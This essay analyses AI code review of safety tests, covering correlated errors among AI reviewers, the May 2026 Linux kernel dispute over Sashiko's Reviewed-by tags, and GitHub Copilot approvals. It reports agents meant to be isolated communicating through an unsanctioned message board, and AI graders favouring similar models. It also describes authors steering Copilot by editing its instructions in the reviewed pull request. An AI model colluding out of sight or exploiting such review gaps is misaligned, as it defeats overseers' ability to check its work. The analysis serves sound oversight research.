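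The overall scores may soon be out of date. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and by mid-November Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. But the models' preference for their own work appeared in the November round, which included the newest models. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety built an agent to decide whether a client would accept a piece of AI-made work, and they likewise concluded in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that human judges are still necessary.

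### Does AI review add to human attention or replace it?

If agents handle routine defects, people could spend more time on questions of purpose and design, or they could spend less time on review. The evidence on how much people review after adopting AI is mixed. Maintainers who adopted Copilot's reviewer handled more comments, while at one company AI replaced some human review.

Many developers use AI to guide their own reading of code. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 57% of 996 respondents used it to understand a pull request or decide where to look, and 25% used it specifically to choose between changes. This can make good use of limited time, but it also lets the agent influence what developers don't read, so they may miss a problem because the agent missed it. The same research found no support for the idea that AI review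 solves the problem of having too much code to review.

People seem to write more when a person comments first than when an AI does. In the study of 1.02 million pull requests, people usually wrote one short reply when an agent had opened the review with a summary. Zhong and colleagues also found reviews in which a person commented first and one of the earlier, simpler AI reviewers joined later. In those reviews, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two when no AI took part. The projects did not assign changes to these kinds of review at random, and difficult changes probably attract more discussion whoever comments first.

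*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that human reviewers in open-source AI research projects wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code as signs of automation increased. If AI leads people to submit longer changes, the rate could fall even when reviewers work as hard as before, but each line would still get less attention. The earlier finding that reviewers approve more agent-written code as they gain experience also suggests that people are reviewing code less closely.

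Comment counts don't show whether people now miss more faults, because a short reply could mean that the agent has done the tedious part well or that the person has stopped checking. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in the code and design of a set of changes, then comparing how many faults people find with and without seeing an AI review.

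## Do many AI reviewers amount to many opinions?

A single AI reviewer misses many faults, so a team may use several and feel safer when they all approve. Their agreement is good evidence only if they err independently, meaning that when one reviewer makes a mistake, the others are no more likely than usual to make it too. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly pass 30% of faulty safety tests. If they err independently, both will pass a given faulty test 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the second is an exact copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, both will pass it 30% of the time, but the team will see the same two approvals as it would from independent reviewers.

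### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking many people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and the voters err independently. If p is greater than one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If p is less than one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, so a single voter is the best choice.

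When voters err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, among nine 90%, and among 37 more than 99%. But 37 exact copies of one voter are still right only 70% of the time, because they always vote the same way.

The theorem applies to reviewers who vote on a question, such as whether a test is ready for release. Much review is closer to a search, in which one reviewer who finds a real bug is enough, even if 36 others miss it. Shared errors weaken both kinds of review, but their effect has to be calculated differently for each.

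### The effective number of reviewers

Most groups of reviewers fall somewhere between full independence and exact copying. A group's effective number of reviewers is the number of fully independent reviewers that would provide as much information as the group does.

To calculate the correlation between two reviewers' errors, written ρ (rho), we score each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0. If each reviewer is wrong with probability p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and ρ is the covariance of the two scores divided by that variance. It is 0 when an error by one reviewer doesn't change the probability of an error by the other, and 1 when they err on exactly the same questions. In the example above, a ρ of 0.39 would mean that both reviewers pass about 17% of the faulty tests.

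The average score of n reviewers is the share of the group that gets a question wrong. Independent errors tend to even out, so this share changes little from one question to the next. Correlated errors make it swing between nearly everyone being right and nearly everyone being wrong. Its variance is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

Variance = [n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) ρ p(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

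For m independent reviewers the variance is p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Dividing the top and bottom by n gives 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As the group grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so m cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, even a thousand reviewers provide less information than two independent ones.

Survey researchers use the same formula when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. The formula assumes that all reviewers have the same error rate and that every pair is equally correlated, so it is approximate for a real group.

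### Nine models, about two opinions

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer can be debatable. For example, "A man holds a guitar on a stage" suggests that a musician is performing but may not imply it. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three existing datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most common human label as correct.

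On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models therefore amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. The first five amounted to 1.96, and by the same formula, no number of such models would exceed about 2.6.

The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli then simulated nine models with the same individual error patterns, including a tendency to do worse on harder items, but whose errors were otherwise independent. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real majority.

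Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent models would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The other two datasets gave similar results, with 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and the best single model beat the majority on both. A separate test, where the models chose the better of two chatbot responses, gave 1.99 effective votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy, and the best one that worked consistently closed about a tenth of the gap.

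People's errors are correlated too. When Kohli drew ten human labels per item from the main dataset, the labels amounted to 5.79 effective votes, well over twice the models' figure but far short of ten. This figure probably overstates people's independence, because the same pool of annotators supplied the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them made on an item counted as correct. Labels from ten colleagues with the same training might also be more alike than ten labels from a large pool.

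Some of the models' supposed errors were also defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity explains only part of the result. The nine models still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

### From sentence pairs to safety review

Reviewing a safety test gives two agents many more ways to differ than choosing one of three labels does, because they can run the code, look up how other tests handle a problem and write a page of comments. Kohli acknowledges that the correlation may be different for code review.

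Measurements on other tasks suggest how correlated the agents' judgments might be. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested up to 67 models on problems with checkable answers. Average correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.53, depending on the subject, while repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80. The table below applies these figures to the 37 agents in the 40-reviewer example.

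| Task | Average ρ | Effective number for 37 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science questions (Chen) | 0.25 | 3.7 |
| Writing programs (Chen) | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| Judging sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.391 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics problems (Chen) | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| Repeated answers from one model (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.2 |

None of these tasks is safety review, so 2.5 is an illustration rather than an estimate. Still, the correlation would have to be very low for the 37 agents to amount to nearly 37 independent opinions. Even at a ρ of 0.05, they would amount to only about 13.

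The three unconnected people could contribute more than their number suggests. If their errors are independent of one another's and of the agents', and everyone has a similar error rate, then at a ρ of 0.391 the whole group provides as much information as about 5.5 independent opinions. Counting all 40 votes equally would reduce this to about 2.9, because the agents' votes would outweigh the people's.

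### Why models make the same mistakes

The correlations don't seem limited to a few models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. That baseline is a little low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But tempting answers alone don't explain why models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, agreed in their errors more often than other pairs.

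More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If the trend continues, each new generation of models will leave fewer faults for a reviewer to miss, but different models will increasingly miss the same ones.

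Shared errors are a particular problem when one model grades another, because a grader that would have given the same wrong answer tends to mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models overstated the accuracy of weaker models when grading them, especially those from the same company.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers could not make a model less similar to a grader to see whether its score would fall.

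Models tend to favour their own output. Using a different model as reviewer avoids pure self-preference, but Goel and colleagues' result suggests that some of the bias will remain if the two models are similar. This matters on GitHub, where most AI reviews of agent-written changes come from the same product that wrote the change.

### Faults that no reviewer sees

When reviewers search for faults instead of voting, the main danger is a common-cause miss, in which something they share hides a fault from all of them. For example, they might all run on a model that has never learned about a certain kind of attack, or rely on a search tool that skips certain files.

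Suppose a shared component hides 20% of faults from every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest. A single reviewer then misses 30% of all faults. The share of faults that all k reviewers miss is s + (1 − s)qᵏ, where s is the share hidden by the shared component and q is each reviewer's chance of missing any other fault. As k grows, this share falls toward s, which is 20% here. The table compares these reviewers with fully independent ones who also miss 30% each.

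| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot | Missed by all, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 21.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 20.0% | less than 0.001% |

Reviewers with the shared component together miss at least 20% of faults, however many there are, while two independent reviewers together miss only 9%. Adding even a mediocre outsider, who independently misses 70% of faults, would reduce the large group's miss rate from 20% to 14%.

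Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow this model from reliability engineering and point out that it overestimates how independent outside reviewers are. Reviewers who share no components may still miss the same faults because some faults are hard to see.

The best-known evidence on this question comes from human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, a method for building reliable software. Several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method works as well as its theory predicts only if the versions fail independently.

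Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

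Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the rest gave the right results in more than 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. A shared background does not explain this, since the common faults the researchers first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which was untrue at the program's limited precision.

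Coding agents have since repeated the pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs by different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same cases. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one is sometimes enough.

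These experiments concern writing programs, not reviewing them. Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one problem and may not extend to others. Still, the experiments show that people and agents can work separately and reach the same wrong answer.

To learn how often a whole group of reviewers will fail together, someone has to count the joint failures directly, because pairwise correlations don't determine it. If three reviewers each miss half of all faults, with no correlation between any two of them, all three might miss the same quarter of the faults, or there might be no fault that all three miss. Chen proves that this gap exists for any group of three or more, so the effective number of reviewers can't settle the question either.

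Chen found that all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, more than twice the share that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. On a set of difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same 7.9%. These percentages represent only 17 and five problems, respectively, and a mistake in an answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

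Chen gave the models 79 science questions in two forms. With multiple-choice answers, there were no questions that every model got wrong, but when the models had to write their own answers, there were ten. Safety review is more like writing an answer, because nobody gives the reviewer a list of possible faults to choose from.

### How to get more out of extra reviewers

Choosing models from different companies seems to reduce the correlation between them only a little. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company were barely more correlated than two from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93.

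Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false statement. They used 15 models with publicly available weights, and for part of the study they read each model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. In one comparison based on internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, that share rose slightly.

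Accuracy usually matters more than this difference in correlation. If two reviewers each wrongly accept a share p of false statements, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share they both accept is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 20%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers that share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving p while leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. A project that picks a weaker model for variety could therefore end up with more shared errors.

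Using different models helps when they are about equally good. Chen found that a group of three different models of similar ability was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three answers from the best single model. But across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average less accurate than the trio's best member, because weaker models sometimes outvoted a stronger one.

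Redundancy can also limit the damage from one bad reviewer. Ron and colleagues grouped their 48 programs into every possible trio and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. More than half of the single-program average came from one very faulty program, which two sound partners could outvote. The worst trios still failed 419 times, so voting didn't help where two members shared a mistake. It still benefits a project that can't tell in advance which reviewer is unreliable.

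Rewording the instructions probably isn't enough to make reviewers differ. Kohli rephrased the task, reversed the order of the answers and made the models' output more random, but the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the effective number to 1.94. But all these changes left the models with the same question and the same information.

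A project could make its reviewers differ more by giving each one a different job, tool or source of evidence. One agent might read the scoring code while another runs the test on a model whose dangerous abilities are already known. If the test rates that model as safe, something is wrong, even if every agent that read the code approved it. A simple rule-based checker could catch blank answers that the test counts as refusals. These checks also miss some errors, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as a language model reading the code.

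Reviewers also have to stay separate while they work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

Projects can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The method misses shared errors when both models accept only the false statement, so finding few contradictions doesn't show that the models are independent.

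A single strong reviewer may still be well worth having. In its developers' test, Sashiko, which reviews Linux kernel patches, found about half of the bugs that people had missed, and that would be just as useful if a second copy added nothing. In Kohli's study, the best single model matched or beat the panel of nine on every dataset. But Kohli could identify that model only by comparing the answers with the human labels. A project could compare its own reviewers in a similar way by planting known faults in old releases and recording which ones each reviewer misses. The same record would show how often all the reviewers miss the same fault.

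## Can an AI agent give a project's formal approval?

A project that knows how well its AI reviewer finds faults still has to decide whether the reviewer's approval should count under the project's rules. A maintainer can check a bug report against the code, so it doesn't matter much who sent it. An approval is harder to check because it means the reviewer found no serious problem and thinks the project should accept the change, and nobody can confirm this without repeating the review.

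Much of an approval's value depends on who gave it. People who approve a change vouch for it under their own names. Others can ask them later why they thought it was safe, and maintainers stop relying on them if they keep approving bad changes. In May 2026, Linux kernel developers argued over whether a machine can vouch for a change and be held accountable in these ways, and decided to reserve their main review tag for people. Less than four months later, GitHub began letting projects count an AI reviewer's approval.

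### The kernel dispute of May 2026

Kernel developers record reviews in tags, which are short lines at the end of a patch's description. A "Reviewed-by" tag gives the reviewer's name and email address. The kernel's rules define it as a statement of opinion that the patch is an appropriate change with no serious technical issues remaining. The tag credits the reviewer and lets maintainers see how much review a patch has had.

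On 15 May, Sashiko, the AI system that reviews kernel patches, posted its own Reviewed-by tag. Kozlowski (2026), a kernel maintainer, objected the next morning in *Stop false review statements*. He pointed out that under the rules, the person who offers the tag declares "I state that" and gives an opinion. He argued that a tool cannot speak as "I" or hold an opinion, and that in ordinary English a reviewer is a person. He also thought Sashiko's reviews were poor, but called this a less important reason.

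Guenter Roeck, who maintains the kernel's hardware-monitoring code, replied that no rule forbade the tag. The kernel had a policy on contributions made with AI, but he knew of none on AI reviews. Sashiko had found many real bugs, some in patches that already had Reviewed-by tags, presumably from people. After several weeks, he trusted its feedback "significantly more than human reviews". He said he would ignore Kozlowski's objections in his own area until there was an official policy.

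Laurent Pinchart accepted part of Roeck's comparison. He wrote that maintainers already trust some reviewers more than others, and that some people's tags mean little. But he argued that the kernel needs more skilled reviewers, and that weak reviews from beginners are worth tolerating because beginners improve. Bots produce reviews on a much larger scale and don't learn from a maintainer's replies, although their developers may improve them.

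The last point is partly a matter of design. Sashiko's detection rate rose sharply within a couple of months, faster than most beginners improve, but that improvement came from its developers and a better model. A maintainer who explains a mistake to a junior colleague helps train a future maintainer, and Sashiko's progress doesn't replace that training.

Konstantin Ryabitsev gave a more practical reason. Adding a name to a patch in this way is a "binding responsibility", he wrote, and many of the kernel's tools automatically copy reviewers on later messages about the code. If the address belongs to a bot, a developer trying to understand a fault may be writing to an address that nobody reads.

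Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the disputed rule, said that automated reviewers "weren't really on the radar" at the time. The rule therefore didn't address them, but he and the people who agreed to it had been thinking of human reviewers. He thought extending it to bots was a stretch.

### Why the estimates of false alarms were so far apart

Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false alarms. Roeck replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were correct. Both figures were impressions, the two men work on different parts of the kernel, and they may have been counting different things.

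This had already happened in an argument over the kernel's memory-management code. According to bexelbie, one maintainer cited a hit rate of about 60%, and another pointed out that this was the rate per review, not per comment. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with three comments each, and six of the reviews each identify one real bug. The hit rate per review is 60%, but 24 of the 30 comments, or 80%, are false alarms.

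People can also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. LWN's *Exelbierd* summarises bexelbie's finding that most Sashiko reviews don't comment on code outside the patch, but those that do often contain several such comments. A developer may regard an accurate report of someone else's old bug as noise. Theodore Tso, who maintains the ext4 file system, said his fellow developers had noticed such reports, along with some about problems they didn't care about, but still judged the reviews quite good. Another maintainer found Sashiko better on C code than on Rust code.

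False alarms waste time, but an approval is wrong when the reviewer has missed a fault, which the false-alarm rate doesn't measure. Kozlowski gave one example, a one-line patch that received Sashiko's tag although the maintainer still found it inadequate. One case can't show how often this happens.

### How the kernel developers settled it

The immediate problem was over within eight hours. Gushchin, Sashiko's lead developer, explained that the tag was meant to tell maintainers that the system had finished its review and found nothing, so that they didn't have to check its website. He had seen it as similar to "Reported-by", a tag that kernel developers have long used to credit tools that find bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that Reported-by records a problem that exists. He suggested an ordinary sentence saying that the tool had found no problems, written so that the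 kernel's software would not treat it as a tag. Gushchin agreed and paused the Reviewed-by tags.

Some developers still wanted a permanent record of AI reviews. Corbet suggested a "Scanned-by" tag. Tso proposed that the tag name the agent and model version, but noted that it wouldn't show what the scan had found. Mauro Carvalho Chehab objected that two runs on the same code can give different results. Tso came to prefer leaving AI reviews on the mailing list, where developers already discuss human ones.

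Meanwhile, Kozlowski proposed a change to the written rules. Under the final version, anyone who offers a Reviewed-by tag must have "done the work" and be "a person with known identity". David Hildenbrand, another kernel developer, had suggested the words "with known identity". Several senior developers endorsed the change, and Corbet applied it on 25 May, nine days after the first complaint.

The words "known identity" also exclude anonymous people, which suggests that the developers wanted to be able to hold reviewers accountable, as well as to exclude machines. Vlastimil Babka, who supported the change, added that a reviewer must agree with the larger design and with making the patch at all, as well as find no bugs. He noted that the kernel's automated test systems don't receive a "Tested-by" tag for every patch in which they find no problems.

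The rule still allows AI to be used in kernel review. Babka's message lets people use a tool to help them, provided they give the tag themselves. Maintainers can still have Sashiko's reviews sent to their mailing lists, as the ext4 developers had decided to do. But the rule can't show whether a person has "done the work", since somebody could read Sashiko's report and offer a tag without reading the patch.

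### Who answers for a change written with AI

The kernel already had a similar rule for authors. Everyone who submits a patch adds a "Signed-off-by" tag, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the person has the right to contribute the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this tag because only humans can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that finds a bug must leave its report for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

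The policy grew out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025 and arrived with version 7.0 of the kernel, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy also asks authors to disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" tag. In *AI in Linux* (2026), DeVault counted just over 1,200 changes with this tag between September 2025 and late July 2026.

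That count is probably too low. Jeff Layton, a kernel developer, argued in July that people did not follow the requirement consistently and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Corbet (2026) reported in *coding-assistants* the same month that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. Chehab doubted that the tag helped at all and proposed instead requiring a person to write each patch, or review and modify it, and to understand exactly what it does.

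The tag originally named the tool and the version of the model. Critics said this gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. The policy now asks only for "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). This change makes independence of components harder to judge. If an author used the same model as Sashiko, the two may share blind spots, but readers could not tell from the new tag that the models were the same.

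### GitHub's Copilot approvals

Since 1 September 2026, every GitHub Copilot review has included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. This assessment does not affect the project's merge requirements. But if administrators turn on a further setting, Copilot can submit an approval that counts towards the required number of approvals.

The setting is off by default, and administrators can control it at three levels. A company with several organisations on GitHub can keep approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation. An organisation can turn approvals on or off for all its repositories, enable them for particular ones, or let each repository's administrators decide. Repository administrators can also choose which files Copilot may approve. A project that publishes safety tests could let Copilot approve changes to its documentation but not to its scoring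 code.

If the author adds commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's. This prevents an author from getting a harmless version approved and then adding something else. The author can request a new review, but Copilot starts one automatically only if the project has set it to review each new version.

Copilot is an unusual approver in other ways too. According to GitHub, it can't see replies to its comments, and it may repeat a resolved comment in a later review. An author therefore can't answer its objections in the discussion, as they could with a colleague. Copilot also reads a project's review instructions from the author's version of the code, not from the project's accepted version. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions.

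Once Copilot's approval counts, an author could weaken independence of control by changing Copilot's instructions in the same pull request that it is reviewing. For example, the author could tell it to treat a risky pattern as intentional. GitHub doesn't say that such an instruction would secure an approval, and a person might notice it. Still, a cautious administrator would keep the instruction files off the list of files that Copilot may approve.

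In a project that requires one approval, a person and Copilot can now satisfy the rule without a second person. The administrator has in effect waived human review for certain files when Copilot approves the change. That may be sensible for minor changes, and the administrator can take responsibility for the decision. But the administrator has not read the particular change, so the project should not describe it as if a second person had read it.

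### Security frameworks that require a second person

Two widely used security frameworks would not treat Copilot's approval as a second person's. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for preventing tampering during software production. At the highest level for source code in version 1.2, two trusted persons, defined as authorised humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. The author can be one of them. If one person has an agent write a change and Copilot approves it, only one trusted person has agreed.

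Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), automatically grades the security practices of open projects. According to the documentation for its Code-Review check, reviews by bots, including AI ones, don't count, because they provide no confidence that a second person understands the change. That matters if the author suddenly becomes unavailable, a concern that barely came up in the kernel dispute. Analysis by bots can instead count towards a separate check on automated code scanning.

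Parts of the kernel's graphics code have a similar rule. Jani Nikula, who works on that code, said at least two people must be involved in a change before anyone adds it. A Reviewed-by tag is one way to record this, he said, and he expected the requirement to remain even if the kernel found a way to record AI reviews.

These rules establish that a second person took part, but not that the person was careful. Scorecard even accepts a change without a recorded approval if someone other than its author merged it. In the 40-reviewer example, the 37 agents would not count towards any of these requirements, while one of the three unconnected people could meet them with a quick glance.

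### Accountability against performance

Roeck's argument is strongest where human approvals mean little. Every bug in Sashiko's test had got past the kernel's human reviewers, and reviewers on GitHub approve more agent-written code, with fewer comments, as they gain experience. If a person approves a change without reading it, a project may learn more from the review of an AI agent that has examined every line than from that approval. A rule that only people can approve changes might then preserve a formality.

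But a reviewer can be good at finding bugs and still give unreliable approvals. Suppose that one patch in ten still contains a serious bug after human review. If an AI reviewer catches 54% of these bugs, as Sashiko did in its developers' test, and never raises a false alarm, about 5% of the patches it passes will still contain one. If it also wrongly flags a fifth of the sound patches, the figure is about 6%. Roughly halving the risk is useful, but it falls far short of showing that no serious issue remains. Human approval may be no better, since nobody has measured how many bugs human reviewers would catch under the same conditions.

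Nikula wrote that criticism from a language model takes work to deal with, but approval is harder, because a maintainer can't know how rigorous the review was if the answer is only "LGTM" (looks good to me). People also write only "LGTM", as Hildenbrand did when he gave a Reviewed-by tag to the patch that simplified the Assisted-by rule. But that patch changed only a few lines, and the other kernel developers know him and can judge how much to rely on his approval.

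An AI reviewer could build a record as well. A project can test it on hundreds of known faults, which would be too much to ask of a volunteer. But the record applies to a particular model, set of instructions and computing budget, and the name "Sashiko" or "Copilot" can stay the same when any of these changes. Gushchin said that Sashiko used an average of 3.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per patch. Someone could run a much cheaper version under the same name. A project that counts AI approvals should therefore record the exact version behind each one and repeat its tests when the version changes.

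Accountability is also less limited to human reviewers than Kozlowski suggested, because an operator can be responsible for how a reviewing agent behaves. When Sashiko's tags caused trouble, Gushchin responded within hours and stopped them. A project could likewise send follow-up questions to the operator instead of the bot. But Gushchin was answering for the system in general and had not examined the patches it tagged. To explain why a particular patch was sound, he would have had to review it himself. An operator who reviewed every patch before the agent approved it would be a human reviewer using an AI tool.

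The objection that people often approve carelessly is therefore a good reason not to treat human approval as proof of a thorough check, but a weaker reason to stop requiring it. Even after a careless approval, the project knows whom to ask and can take away that person's authority to approve. It can also switch off an AI reviewer, but that means nothing to the agent and can't make it more careful next time. However, it is uncertain how much the prospect of blame improves human reviews, and none of the developers in the dispute offered evidence on this.

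The requirement also protects against an author who wants to slip in a harmful change. The author can't be sure what a colleague will notice or ask, and can't repeatedly test the change on them in advance, although a careless colleague may still offer little protection. If the approver is a publicly available AI system, the author can run a copy in private and revise the change until it passes. Sashiko's code and instructions are public, for example, although its results vary from run to run.

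The case for AI approval is strongest where a mistake would be easy to notice and reverse, and where the project mainly needs to know that a competent reviewer has checked the work. It is much weaker for the scoring code of a safety test, where a fault could make a dangerous model look harmless for months. A project can require both a clean AI review and a person's approval for such code. It would get most of the benefit Roeck described and still have someone who can explain the decision, though it would save little human time.

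## Can AI comments and votes count towards consensus on a standard?

A software project can choose whose approval it counts, and a bad choice mostly affects its own users. Technical standards affect a wider group, including people who had no part in writing them, because laws and contracts refer to the standards. Standards bodies justify this influence partly by claiming consensus, which requires knowing whose view each comment or vote expresses. A comment or vote from an AI agent may not express anyone's view.

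### How a committee makes a standard

Many international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members represent countries. Experts in a working group first write a working draft. A technical committee then studies a committee draft and, once it reaches consensus, sends the text on as a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2025). A final draft must pass a confirmation vote with the same threshold before ISO publishes the standard (ISO, 2025).

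The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and relies on "harmonised" European standards for much of the technical detail. Once the European Commission has formally cited such a standard, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, StandICT.eu expects providers of high-risk systems to use these standards when they put products on the EU market. A company could therefore pass a faulty test in a standard and be presumed to comply with the law.

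The Illinois safety act also draws on recognised standards, and a suitable one may soon exist. In June 2026, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited people to join work on a consensus standard for the most advanced general-purpose models, covering risks such as help with biological weapons. ANSI accredits the organisations that write American National Standards.

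### Objections, interests and headcounts

The procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the concerned interests. Reaching consensus also requires trying to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

The "concerned interests" are groups that the standard will affect, such as manufacturers, users and regulators. The definition sets no percentage, so sustained opposition from consumer groups could prevent consensus however many manufacturers approved. An AI agent can raise a substantial issue, but it isn't a manufacturer, a user or a regulator, so its opposition matters under this definition only if it conveys the view of somebody who is.

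IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, relies more on vote counts. A balloting group votes on each draft, with one vote per member, and no category of interest may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of the members must return a ballot. At least 75% of votes must be in favour, not counting abstentions or votes against without comments. The vote is invalid if abstentions make up 30% or more of the returned ballots.

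Under these thresholds, a draft can pass with the support of fewer than half the group. In a group of 40, 30 returned ballots are enough. If eight of those 30 are abstentions, the draft needs only 17 approvals from the remaining 22, so it can pass with five members still opposed.

IEEE SA compensates for this by requiring the committee to answer objections. The people who handle comments must consider every one that arrives on time, record whether they accepted, revised or rejected the proposed change, and explain any revision or rejection. They send unresolved objections back to the whole group with the objector's name, the exact comment and their response, so that other members can change their votes. But once they have done this and approval stands at 75%, the standard meets IEEE's requirements for consensus even if an objector remains unconvinced.

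The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, rejects voting. It has no formal membership, so it couldn't easily decide who would get a vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains its alternative, "rough consensus", in which the chair of a working group looks for technical objections that nobody has answered. If a few participants point out that a protocol will congest the network and nobody replies, there is no consensus, even if 100 people then write that the document is ready. The group may reject an objection, but only after considering it properly.

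A large number of opponents doesn't determine whether there is consensus either. Resnick imagines someone whose objection has already been answered recruiting 100 people, mostly colleagues, to repeat it. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, the chair can declare rough consensus despite the 100 objections.

AI agents make this defence more work for the chair. Resnick's recruits fell silent because they had nothing to add, whereas 100 agents could each send a different and plausible technical reply. They still couldn't win by outnumbering the other participants, but the chair would have to read every reply to find out whether any raised a new issue.

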